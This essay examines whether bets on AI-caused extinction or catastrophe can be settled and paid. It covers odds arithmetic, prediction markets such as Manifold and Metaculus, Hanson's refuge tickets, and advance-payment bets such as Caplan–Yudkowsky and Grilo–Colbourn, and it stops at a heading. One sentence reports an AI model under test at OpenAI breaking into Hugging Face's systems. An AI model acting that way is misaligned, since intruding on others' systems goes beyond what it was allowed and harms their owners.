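# Can bets on AI catastrophe be settled before the catastrophe arrives?

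## Bets, odds and the moment of settlement

In a bet on AI catastrophe, people who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence stake money on the disagreement. Usually an AI pessimist, who gives catastrophe a substantial probability, bets against an AI optimist, who gives it a negligible one. A person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster is called their p(doom). Economists such as Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan have pressed people who state such probabilities to bet on them. The usual reply is that nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world. The strength of that reply depends on which event the bet names and when each side pays.

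The question reached a wide public in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, backed him the next day. Hubinger put his own odds of extinction by AI in the next ten years above 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He worries about superintelligence, AI more capable than the most capable humans, arising once AI systems improve themselves. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly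 bad could come "in the next few years", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Estimates of this size were not new. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, reported more than 110 million views of Coxon's post and cited older estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher (10% to 20% for extinction), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (25% that things go "really, really badly"). People without a commercial interest in AI also give such estimates. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10% or more.

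Many people think these estimates mean very little. Hinton has called estimates like his a "wild guess", and the Talking Points Memo article *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compared them to a late-night dormitory bull session, with percentages attached to things nobody knows how to quantify. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they need not worry about extinction by 2030.

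Economists instead take the numbers at face value and ask why the people who state them don't act on them. In August, Cowen's *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) challenged those people to buy options that pay out in a market crash, or admit that deep down they don't expect things to go so badly. Yglesias (2026) answered in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish, and that one such tip, "buy Nvidia", had paid off for him. Others fell back on the slogan that you cannot short the apocalypse (shorting an asset means betting that its price will fall), which the pessimist newsletter *AI 185 preference cascade* states as plain truth. In October, the podcaster Shapira was still arguing with Cowen's question in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

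### From odds to a probability

Odds compare what the two sides stand to lose. In August 2026 William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together staked $60,000 that American real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. The written terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), give the odds as 4:1.

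Suppose a member of the fast-growth side thinks the probability of such growth is p. Counting the side's money as one pot, the average result is

p × $240,000 − (1 − p) × $60,000.

The expected gain is zero when p is 60,000 divided by 300,000, or 20%. You find this break-even probability by dividing your own stake by the sum of the two stakes. Someone who thinks the probability is 30% expects the pot to gain $30,000, while someone who thinks it is 10% expects the pot to lose $30,000 and would do better on the other side. So joining the bet for the money shows only whether a person's estimate is above or below 20%. MacAskill's own figure might be 25% or 80%. To find out, someone would have to offer him bets at different odds and see where he stopped accepting.

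The rule also works in reverse. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 9:1, so if payment were certain, a person with Hubinger's beliefs should be glad to stake $1,000 against $9,000. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that answers to a December 2024 survey on extinction or extreme disempowerment had a lower quartile of 1%, a median of 10% and an upper quartile of 25%. A bet at 9:1 would therefore divide the respondents roughly in half between its two sides. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who has given the figure as 99.99%, should be content to stake $9,999 to win $1. Prediction markets use the same arithmetic. Their contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and costs 20 cents has a break-even probability of 20%.

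All of this assumes that the winner gets paid, and that a dollar is worth as much to the winner in one outcome as in the other. Both assumptions are roughly true for an election, but neither is true for extinction.

### Extinction, catastrophe and ordinary harm

A bet on AI "doom" has to specify which event it covers, because people use the word in at least three ways. Axios found in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

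Extinction is the death of all humans. Catastrophe here means a disaster that causes mass deaths or collapse but leaves survivors. Forecasting surveys often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. Anything less is ordinary AI harm, which can still be severe. *The Big Whine*, an opinion column in the National Memo, imagines an AI system that destroys a bank's records beyond recovery and another that seizes a city's traffic lights and causes many crashes. Some ordinary harm has already happened. In July 2026, an AI model being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

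Sorted this way, the published numbers are answers to different questions. Hubinger was talking about extinction. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover much more. The 2024 survey asked researchers a question that combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people are alive but no longer in charge, and their answers do not show how much of the 10% belongs to each. Caplan's bets count the world as not ended so long as there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth", so a researcher whose 10% was nearly all disempowerment could accept those terms and have no disagreement with Caplan worth betting on.

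Ordinary harm is easy to bet on because people already do it in the markets every day. According to *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a September column in the Hindustan Times, fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped lift the shares of security firms; CrowdStrike's price more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times its forecast earnings. But someone who made money on CrowdStrike was right about hacking, which doesn't settle whether AI will cause extinction. Gary Marcus accepts that AI is already doing damage and still rejects the extinction forecast, so he and Coxon would have nothing to disagree about in a bet on damage alone.

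### When the money moves

Settlement is the moment when a bet's result becomes final and the loser owes the money. Payment usually follows settlement, but it doesn't have to. In a bet on AI catastrophe, money can change hands at four moments.

The optimist in a bet on AI catastrophe can pay at the start, so that the pessimist can use the money before any catastrophe. If humanity survives to an agreed date, the pessimist pays back a larger sum. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who owes him $500 plus inflation if humanity reaches 1 January 2030.

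A bet can pay out at a warning step, an event on the way to a catastrophe that people can see before the worst happens. If an AI system caused a frightening accident and share prices collapsed, anyone who had bought put options, contracts that give the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, could cash them in while banks and shops were still working. Cowen's challenge therefore relies on there being such a step and on investors taking fright when they see it.

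Payment can come at the disaster itself, as with insurance. Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter, sketches an "AI doom swap" in which the worried party pays regular premiums and collects when a defined "event" occurs. Its author thinks a bank would write something similar for a customer with a few million dollars. Ordinary insurers, however, have been trying to avoid AI risks. According to the Hindustan Times column, Insurance Services Office, which writes standard terms for the industry, released a template this year that excludes damage by generative AI from a wide range of claims, and several big firms have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks. Even where cover exists, it helps only if the insurer, the customer and a court that can enforce payment all survive the disaster.

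The money can also move at a deadline that the world survives. The growth bet has its deadline at the end of 2033, and either side may win it. In an extinction bet with a deadline, only the optimist can ever collect at that point. Caplan's bet with Colburn uses two of the four moments, with money changing hands at the start and settlement in 2030.

### What the bets are for

A well-known argument for betting on one's claims comes from the 2012 US presidential election. That autumn the forecaster Nate Silver, whose statistical model then gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election, offered the television host Joe Scarborough a $1,000 bet on Obama. Scarborough had called Silver a joke and said the race was a toss-up. The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet* reports that the public editor of the New York Times, which carried Silver's blog, scolded him even though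 the money was to go to the Red Cross.

Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's colleague and co-blogger, defended Silver in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). His main claim was that a bet costs a bullshitter more than an honest speaker, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He also addressed the concern that betting gives a forecaster a stake in the result. He pointed out that Silver need not choose a side, because at the odds his own model implied, between 3 and 4 to 1, he should be willing to take either, and a coin toss could decide which. Tabarrok proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary this way and not tell him which side he was on until after the election.

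If two people both say the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each bets $100 on it at 9:1, the one who means it expects to break even. The one who privately believes the chance is one in a thousand expects to win 90 cents and lose $99.90, so exaggerating the risk costs that person about $99 on average.

In a later Marginal Revolution post, *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that a tax on bullshit also reduces its supply. People who know they may have to bet think harder and make more exact claims, because a bet needs terms that both parties can check. To turn "doom, 20%" into a bet, a person has to specify the event, the deadline and who decides the outcome, which improves the claim even if no money changes hands.

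In a 2013 Econlib post, Caplan defended betting as a very good way to find out what people really think and to work out who is right. A bet can do either without doing the other. Tabarrok describes how the blogger Noah Smith made bets with two people, each of whom thought he was an idiot for doing so, and arranged the bets so that he could not lose. When the bets settled, people would learn who was right but not what Smith believed. Tabarrok concludes that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily".

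Cowen has long been less enthusiastic about personal wagers than his colleagues. In an exchange that Caplan reprinted on Econlib (2009), he feared that an obligation to bet would become "a tax upon ideas", and suggested that scholars' investment portfolios were their real bets. Caplan's considered answer was that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners correct them. Cowen later compared small bets between friends to sports loyalties. His 2026 challenge is consistent with these views, since it asks the pessimists to take a position in the market rather than make a personal bet. Tabarrok thinks portfolios are worse evidence than bets because there are far more possible futures than assets to buy, so a portfolio can show at most a few coarse beliefs.

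Finding out who was right is the hardest of the three aims when the subject is extinction. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 is 10%. The world then survives nine times out of ten, and the pessimist loses the bet despite having stated the correct probability. Survival is also weak evidence for the optimist. An observer who began evenly divided between "10%" and "zero" should move only to about 53% for "zero" when 2030 arrives. Caplan concedes in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* that one bet proves little, and relies instead on betting records, his own then being 14 wins out of 14. A record is more persuasive because it covers many separate questions. A hundred people signing Caplan's terms with a hundred optimists would not create such a record, because a single fact would settle all their contracts the same way on 1 January 2030.

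## Why a bet payable on extinction cannot be collected

In July 1945, in the hours before the first test of a nuclear bomb, Enrico Fermi invited his fellow physicists to bet on whether the explosion would set the air on fire, and whether such a fire would burn only New Mexico or the whole world, according to OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, a history from the US Department of Energy. He was joking at the expense of Edward Teller, who had raised the worry, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* explains. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*.

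Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, had made a more ordinary bet. He staked ten dollars against a month of George Kistiakowsky's pay that the bomb would not work at all. The blast knocked Kistiakowsky over, though he was more than five miles away. He got up, slapped Oppenheimer on the back and told him he owed ten dollars.

Fermi's bet had three possible outcomes, which differed in how easily a winner could have collected. If the atmosphere did not ignite, the winners could have collected that morning. If the fire destroyed only New Mexico, everyone at the test site would have died, but a friend who had joined the bet from Chicago could still have claimed from a loser's estate. If the fire destroyed the world, anyone who had predicted it would have won but could not have collected.

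### What a winner needs

To collect on a bet, the winner has to be alive, money has to buy something, and the loser has to be able to pay. A bet can fail on any one of these, and each can fail partly. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some disaster happens, and a buyer thinks the disaster has probability p. The most the buyer should pay is

p × a × m × d,

where a is the chance that the buyer survives the disaster, m is the share of its usual value that money keeps afterwards, and d is the chance that the loser pays. For an election all three are close to 1, so the price is close to p. (This leaves out interest, which matters below.)

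For extinction, a is zero, so the price is zero whatever p is. A slow extinction doesn't help much. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a post on betting markets and existential risk, points out that many disasters would take time to kill everyone, as when a nuclear winter sets off one failure after another. People would be alive during that time and might badly want the money. But a contract on extinction pays only when the last human has died, when nobody is left to collect.

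A bet on the death of a tenth of humanity might still be collected. If the deaths fell at random, the buyer would have a 90% chance of surviving, and heirs could collect for many of the buyers who died. Whether money kept its value and whether the loser paid would depend on the kind of disaster. Banks might still be open after a pandemic, but they might not be after a war or after an AI system had seized the power grid. A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* thought that an AI that killed that many people would in most cases kill everyone, and that it was unlikely to kill half a billion without disrupting the site's payouts. If money keeps half its value and the loser pays two times out of three, a × m × d is 0.3, and a buyer who believes the disaster has a 10% chance should pay 3 cents for a contract that pays $1. Someone who read the price as a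 probability would think the buyer believed the chance was 3%.

In a financial collapse, nearly everyone survives, but the loser of a bet may be unable to pay. The American insurer AIG had sold protection against mortgage losses before 2008, and its customers got their money because the US government rescued it. Money may also be worth more than usual in a collapse, because a dollar matters more to someone who has just lost a job and half their savings. A buyer might therefore pay 12 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event with a 10% chance occurs, and the price would then overstate the probability.

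The objection that a winner couldn't collect is decisive for bets on extinction, serious for bets on a catastrophe and slight for bets on a market crash. Cowen's challenge to buy options is about a crash, so a pessimist can't answer it by saying that nobody would be alive to collect. The pessimist has to argue instead that extinction might come without a crash first.

In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox notes that settling a bet could be a problem even if the bettors survive. Money might lose its meaning in an extreme utopia, or the bettors might have changed beyond recognition, copied thousands of times or merged with other minds. Fox himself has a bet with the economist Robin Hanson on whether the AI that first dominates humans will derive from emulations of human brains. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund is worth by then, and the bet is void if its terms no longer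 make much sense.

### A contract that pays one dollar on extinction

Suppose a prediction market sells contracts on whether humans will be extinct by 1 January 2030. A "yes" contract pays $1 if they are, and a "no" contract pays $1 if they are not. Markets usually create the two as a pair, with one trader buying the "yes" and another buying the "no". Their payments add up to the $1 that the winner will receive.

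A "yes" contract on extinction pays its dollar only when nobody is left to spend it. A contract held to the end is therefore worth nothing to its holder, whether they think the chance of extinction is 90% or zero.

The "no" contract pays $1 in every future in which its holder is around to use it, and a bank deposit can do the same. At 4% interest, 88 cents deposited in October 2026 grows to $1 by January 2030, so nobody should pay more than 88 cents for the contract. This applies to pessimists as well as optimists, because extinction would wipe out the deposit and the contract alike. The contract is in effect a loan, and its price follows interest rates. If rates fell to 2%, it would be worth 94 cents, even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

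Together the two contracts are worth 88 cents, but creating them costs a dollar, so two traders who both planned to hold their contracts to the end would never make the trade. It happens only if someone buys the "yes" for another reason, such as reselling it at a higher price or making a public point. If such buyers push the "yes" up to 12 cents, even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive has no reason to buy "no" and push the price back down, because buying "no" at 88 cents earns no more than a bank deposit. The 12-cent price therefore reflects the interest rate, not a 12% chance of extinction.

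Paying interest on the traders' stakes wouldn't fix the contract. The price of "no" would rise to nearly $1 and the price of "yes" would fall to nearly $0, again regardless of what anyone believed. Caplan's payment to Colburn is also a loan, but it can work as a bet because the pessimist gets the money at the start.

### Extinction questions on Manifold and Metaculus

Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency called mana, has many questions about human extinction. Under the rules for one about extinction by 2030, a single living human anywhere in the observable universe settles the question as "no". The question's creator wrote in the comments that the incentives that normally make prediction markets accurate become a drawback when the question is about extinction. He added that people could still collect on a "yes" if every human had become an uploaded mind running on a computer,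 because no biological humans would be left and the uploads could claim their mana.

Traders can't put mana, Manifold's play money, in a bank, but they can put it to better use in another market. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* gives this as a reason why even "no" is an unattractive purchase, and concludes that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, calls them polls weighted by mana. The prices fit that description. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts from several sites, found that Manifold's figures for AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all lay between 12% and 13%. If traders were pricing the "no" contracts as loans, the 2150 contract would be far cheaper than the 2060 one, and the "yes" figures would climb steeply with the date.

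Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is highly likely to cause human extinction, tried to get around the problem with a question that closes early. It asks whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, but in 2027 it becomes void and everyone gets their mana back. Until then, traders can profit if the price moves their way. A pessimist who buys at 10% can sell at a profit if the price reaches 20%, before any extinction happens.

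This gives people a reason to buy "yes", but it removes the only thing that ties the price to the facts. Someone who buys on the last day before the question becomes void gets the mana back whatever the price, so they have no reason to prefer one price to another. Someone who buys the week before is guessing what that last buyer will do, and so on back to the first trade. The price therefore reflects what traders expect other traders to think. At the time of the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky's question stood at 13% and an ordinary question on the same event at 5%. The ordinary question's price may have been too low because only "no" can pay, or Yudkowsky's may have been too high because it attracted people who already agreed with him. The post's author could not tell which figure was more accurate, and neither question will ever settle in a way that shows which was.

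The latest figures differ even more. In June 2026, Manifold's question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that tracks markets on the site. Metaculus users, who submit probabilities and stake no money, gave 1% in October 2025 to *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, a question about extinction from any cause that the user jzima opened in 2017. They gave 2% to a narrower question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024).

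Metaculus' figures for catastrophe are higher. In the same month, its users gave a 33% chance that, at some point before 2100, the human population would fall by at least a tenth within five years. They gave a 27% chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened, which implies about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe. Some of the gap between 9% and 2% must exist because killing nearly everyone is harder than killing a tenth. We can't tell from these figures how much comes from the way people answer questions when they can never be proved wrong.

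### Why the survivors always see "no"

Metaculus scores forecasts but doesn't pay for correct ones. A correct forecast of extinction still couldn't be scored, because someone has to be alive to calculate the score.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believed extinction had a 10% chance, and every possible future counted, a forecast of 10% would score 0.01 in the nine futures out of ten where humanity survives and 0.81 in the tenth, or 0.09 on average. A forecast of zero would score 0 in the first nine and 1 in the tenth, or 0.10 on average. The honest forecast does slightly better, as it should under a good scoring rule.

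An extinction forecast can be scored only in futures where someone survives to score it. In those futures, a forecast of 10% receives a Brier penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of zero receives none. Forecasting zero therefore earns the best possible score, even if the real chance was 50%. Survivors only ever see extinction questions settle as "no", so a long record of such questions would favour the optimists, however close the escapes had been.

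In the Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, the creator promises to poll philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100 on what the right probability of extinction or worse by 2075 was in 2023. The price was 38%. The judges will all be survivors, but they could look at how things went and decide that humanity had been lucky. They would need to be much better than people are now at working out the odds of things that didn't happen.

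*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* finds a further difficulty that would remain even if the winners could collect. People who overrate a rare disaster lose a little money regularly, while people who underrate it lose nothing until it happens. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, someone who insists that the chance is zero has a 60% chance of getting through a fifty-year career without losing a bet. A market on survivable disasters could in principle cover enough countries and years for the optimists' losses to show up, but extinction can't be repeated in this way. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that one large forecasting tournament on these risks spent most of its prize money on other questions, such as smaller disasters along the way.

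### Hanson's places in a refuge

Hanson has proposed a market that would not pay out in money, an idea he meant seriously even though he called it a new height of silliness. In *Refuge Markets* he argues that speculators on the end of the world need something to trade now that stays valuable as close to the end as possible. He suggests tickets to a refuge in a mine, with years of food and power, that would house forty expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Each ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a given period, and people could trade the tickets years ahead.

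The price of a refuge ticket would rise with the chance of disaster, but it would also rise with wealth and change with interest rates. To correct for this, Hanson's later version, in *Compare Refuge, Resort*, puts an equally spartan resort with little protection next to each refuge. Suppose a week at the resort is worth $500, and a buyer would give $500,000 for a place underground in a disaster. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that a disaster happens that week and the refuge honours the ticket, the refuge ticket is worth an extra $50, which makes it 1.1 times the price of the resort ticket. Interest rates affect both prices equally, so they don't change this ratio.

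The ratio doesn't give the probability of disaster, since nobody knows how much buyers would pay to be underground. But Hanson mainly wants to compare policies. He would sell some tickets valid only if, say, a geo-engineering programme had begun by a certain date, and others valid only if it hadn't. A ratio of 1.2 with the programme and 1.1 without it would mean that traders think the programme doubles the risk. The unknown $500,000 cancels out if it is the same in both cases.

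Tickets entitle the holder to shelter, so they don't require money to keep its value, but they do less about the other two requirements. The holder must still reach the refuge alive, and Fox notes that there may be no time. Whoever runs the refuge takes the loser's place and must let in strangers with tickets during the catastrophe. One reader of Hanson's first post predicted that those in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson replied in the later post that useful prices need only a substantial chance that the tickets will be honoured, and that the comparison between policies goes wrong only if this chance depends on the policy. That seems right for geo-engineering, but it is less obvious for a policy that affects how much control governments keep over AI, since the same policy might determine who controls access to the refuge.

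Fox's other condition, that shelters help at all, is the hardest to meet for AI. If a refuge works, humanity is not extinct, so a ticket is useful only in disasters that some people survive. A pessimist who expects a hostile superintelligence to reach the people in the mine too would pay no more for a week there than for a week at the resort. Neither would an optimist who expects no disaster, so the ratio would be 1 for both.

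## Bets in which the optimist pays first

A pessimist can't collect on a bet after extinction, but the optimist can pay beforehand. The economist Garett Jones described such a bet on Econlib (2012). The optimist gives the pessimist $1 now, and if the disaster doesn't happen, the pessimist repays it with the normal return and a little extra. Jones called this an "uninsurance policy" because, unlike an insurer, the pessimist pays out only if there is no disaster. The optimist, who is nearly sure that no disaster is coming, expects to earn about as much as from any other investment.

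Paying in advance meets all three conditions for collecting a bet, but the optimist then has to wait years and trust the pessimist to repay.

### Three bets and their terms

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky drafted the terms to settle ambiguous cases in advance. Caplan wins if someone deliberately destroys the world with an AI they control, but Yudkowsky wins if an AI that someone built and turned loose destroys it. Caplan also wins if everyone still seems to be walking around on Earth, even if someone argues that an AI is deceiving them all. If either man dies, his heirs take over, though Yudkowsky's heir owes nothing unless they inherited more than $200 from him.

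Because Caplan wins if any biological humans are left, Yudkowsky would owe the money even after a catastrophe that killed almost everybody.

The next bet was a hundred times larger. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety work, but he had come to think that money did more good in animal welfare. He looked for someone very worried about AI who would take a bet that could increase his donations to animals, as he explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). Greg Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, was at most five years away, and that the chance of doom was about 90% if it arrived. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

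Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation Grilo chooses, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. When they made the bet, Grilo planned to choose The Humane League, an animal charity.

Caplan's second bet, for $250 against $500, is with the same Greg Colbourn, whose name he spells "Colburn". Caplan (2026), in *Bet On It*, announced it on 21 April and kept the deadline from his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky. He says the terms are the same, and the pessimist does repay double in both bets, but Yudkowsky had nearly thirteen years to repay and Colbourn has less than four. Caplan points out that the shorter wait makes the new bet much better for him.

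### What the pessimist has to believe

Suppose the optimist pays X now and the pessimist repays Y after T years if humanity survives, with both sums in today's money. Let r be the real interest rate, the yearly return on safe savings after inflation. To have Y ready in T years, the pessimist must put Y / (1+r)^T in the bank today. If s is the probability that humanity survives, the repayment costs the pessimist s × Y / (1+r)^T on average, in today's money. The pessimist gains if that is less than X, which means

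s < X(1+r)^T / Y.

The break-even probability of extinction is 1 minus the right-hand side.

At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 banked when the 2017 bet was made in mid-January would grow to $129 by 1 January 2030, 12.96 years later. So Yudkowsky gains if he thinks the chance of survival is below 129/200, or about 65%, which makes his break-even probability of extinction about 35%.

The rule for ordinary odds gives the same answer. Repaying $200 in 2030 costs $155 in 2017 money. Yudkowsky received $100 up front, so he is risking $55 to win $100, and his break-even probability is 55 divided by 155, or 35%. In the 2026 bet, Colbourn's $500 repayment costs $465 in today's money, so he is risking $215 to win $250, and his break-even probability is 46%.

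The interest rate matters a great deal, especially over a long period.

| Bet | Years | Optimist's real return if repaid | Break-even probability of extinction at r = 2% | at r = 5% | at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 12.96 | 5.5% a year | 35% | 6% | none: the pessimist gains even if survival is certain |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 20.8% a year | 46% | 40% | 29% |
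| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.70 | 20.6% a year | 46% | 40% | 29% |

Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without the bet. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than the end of the world.

The break-even figures also cover different lengths of time. At 2% interest, Yudkowsky needed to think the risk of extinction averaged 3.3% a year for thirteen years, while Colbourn needs to think it averages more than 15% a year until 2030. Many pessimists would turn down both bets. Someone who puts extinction at 10% over the next ten years, roughly the figure Evan Hubinger gave in September, would need much better terms, repaying at most $135 in ten years for $100 now. An optimist who accepted those terms would earn 3.1% a year after inflation, about one percentage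 point more than a bank would pay.

Over ten years, a disagreement between a 10% and a zero chance of catastrophe is worth only about one percentage point of interest a year. That is small compared with the other risks of a ten-year loan to a private person.

### Whether the pessimist will pay

Suppose an optimist pays a pessimist X now, and the pessimist promises to pay back Y in T years. The optimist gets the money back only if humanity survives and the pessimist then pays. Let s be the chance that humanity survives, q the chance that a surviving pessimist pays, and r the annual interest rate. The optimist expects to gain if their estimate of s × q is above X(1+r)^T / Y. For the pessimist to expect a gain too, their estimate of s has to be below that same number.

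Grilo did this calculation before he paid. He keeps his savings in global shares, which he assumed would return 5% a year after inflation, so his €10,000 would otherwise have grown to about €12,000 over 3.67 years. He therefore needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 on average, and he expected to receive 90%. Since he put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, practically all of the missing 10% must have been doubt about the payment. His figures imply that Colbourn was more than 200,000 times as likely to default as AI was to cause human extinction.

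That leaves plenty of room for a deal on Colbourn's terms, but none on the gentler terms for a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 10%. The pessimist would repay at most $135 after ten years. An optimist who was certain of survival, but shared Grilo's 90% confidence in the borrower, would need at least $135. Neither would have a reason to sign, despite their disagreement about extinction.

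Jones saw the pessimist's own trustworthiness as the main obstacle, writing that the pessimist's "barrier to riches isn't the apocalypse". He suggested that a pessimist who received $1 today should repay $2 after twelve years if they could offer collateral (property the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay), and perhaps $4 if they couldn't. These repayments amount to interest of about 6% a year with collateral and 12% without, so about half of the higher rate was for the risk that the pessimist wouldn't repay.

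The distrust is worse here than with an ordinary borrower, because the borrower's reason for taking the money is also a reason not to save any. A reader named Sam commented under Caplan's 2017 post that Yudkowsky's credit risk surely had something to do with his views on AI. A commenter under Grilo's post argued that if you think the world is almost certainly doomed, and that extra money might help to prevent it, it seems crazy not to spend everything and worry about your reputation only if you survive. Colbourn answered that burning common goods for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger, and that he valued his public reputation more than the sums involved. Grilo was reassured that Colbourn wanted the money for a cause rather than for himself. Grilo also expected the world to look about as risky in 2027 as it did in 2024, so that Colbourn would not be much more desperate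 by then.

People have also looked for stronger security than a reputation. Colbourn considered offering his house as collateral, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He could leave the money with an escrow agent, a neutral party who holds it until the result is known, but both sides would have to trust the agent, and he couldn't use the money in the meantime. Colbourn keeps much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, which a contract that runs automatically on a blockchain could hold as collateral. The contract would need to hold much more than the debt, in case prices fell sharply.

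bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, tried to avoid the wager altogether. bruce, a forum user, gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Separately, Colbourn promised him or a charity of his choice $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, so long as more than a billion biological humans are alive on each date. The return is a little over 20% a year, about the same as in Colbourn's other bets. The threshold of a billion also changes the event. Colbourn would owe nothing after a catastrophe that killed nine people in ten, whereas on Caplan's terms he would still have to pay. bruce shared the template because he thought that doubts about enforcement were holding such deals back, though he warned that a deed was no guarantee.

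### Money set aside for repayment

Collateral and escrow protect the optimist but create a problem for the pessimist. Simon Lermen, who thinks the economists' challenge makes little sense in this form, argues that if the pessimist spends the money, the optimist has no reason to expect repayment. He argues that a pessimist who instead saves it, along with enough to cover the doubled repayment, has locked up twice the original sum until the end of the world and gained nothing from the bet.

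Under the 2026 terms, Colbourn must set aside $465 today to be sure of having $500 in 2030. That is Caplan's $250 plus $215 of his own. If he would otherwise have spent that $215, he is worse off whether the world ends or not. Some commenters on the Grilo bet made the same point. One told Colbourn he would do better to give his own money to PauseAI than to lock up twice as much so that he could give it someone else's.

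The objection depends on what the pessimist would otherwise do with the money. Someone who has $10,000 and thinks the world has an even chance of surviving past 2030 might spend half now and save the other half. Caplan's $250 lets this person spend more now, and if the world survives, the $465 repayment comes out of the existing savings. The pessimist therefore gains if the world ends and loses if it survives, without having to lock up any extra money. Colbourn replied to commenters along these lines, saying he planned to keep about half of his wealth for longer than five years because he thought there was about a 50% chance of getting that far.

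Lermen's argument works better against someone who is nearly certain of extinction. Such a person would have few savings, so repayment would mean going without now, and a sensible optimist wouldn't lend to them. Advance payment therefore suits people with less extreme estimates, which on the 2026 terms means those who put the chance of extinction by 2030 somewhat above 46% but still save for retirement.

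One reader suggested to Lermen that the pessimist could repay a year after the deadline. A pessimist who signed Caplan's 2026 terms with this change could spend everything by 1 January 2030 and, if the world was still there, spend 2030 earning the $500. Another reader asked how this differed from moving the deadline back a year, and was told that the result would still be final on the original date. The pessimist would never have to save while still expecting the end, because the repayment would come from wages earned after the danger had passed. Anyone with a job could repay $500 this way, but few people could earn enough in a year to repay several hundred thousand dollars.

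Spending the money on prevention also answers part of Lermen's complaint that the pessimist would have only a brief and mostly useless time to enjoy it. Colbourn thought that a given sum was worth far more to PauseAI in 2024 than twice that sum would be in 2028. Pledging a house avoids the dilemma in another way, as the writer gwern noted under Jones's post. Someone who mortgages their home can spend the lender's money and still live there until the end. The pessimist loses nothing by pledging a house they can still use, but they could borrow against it from a bank instead.

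### Why not borrow from a bank?

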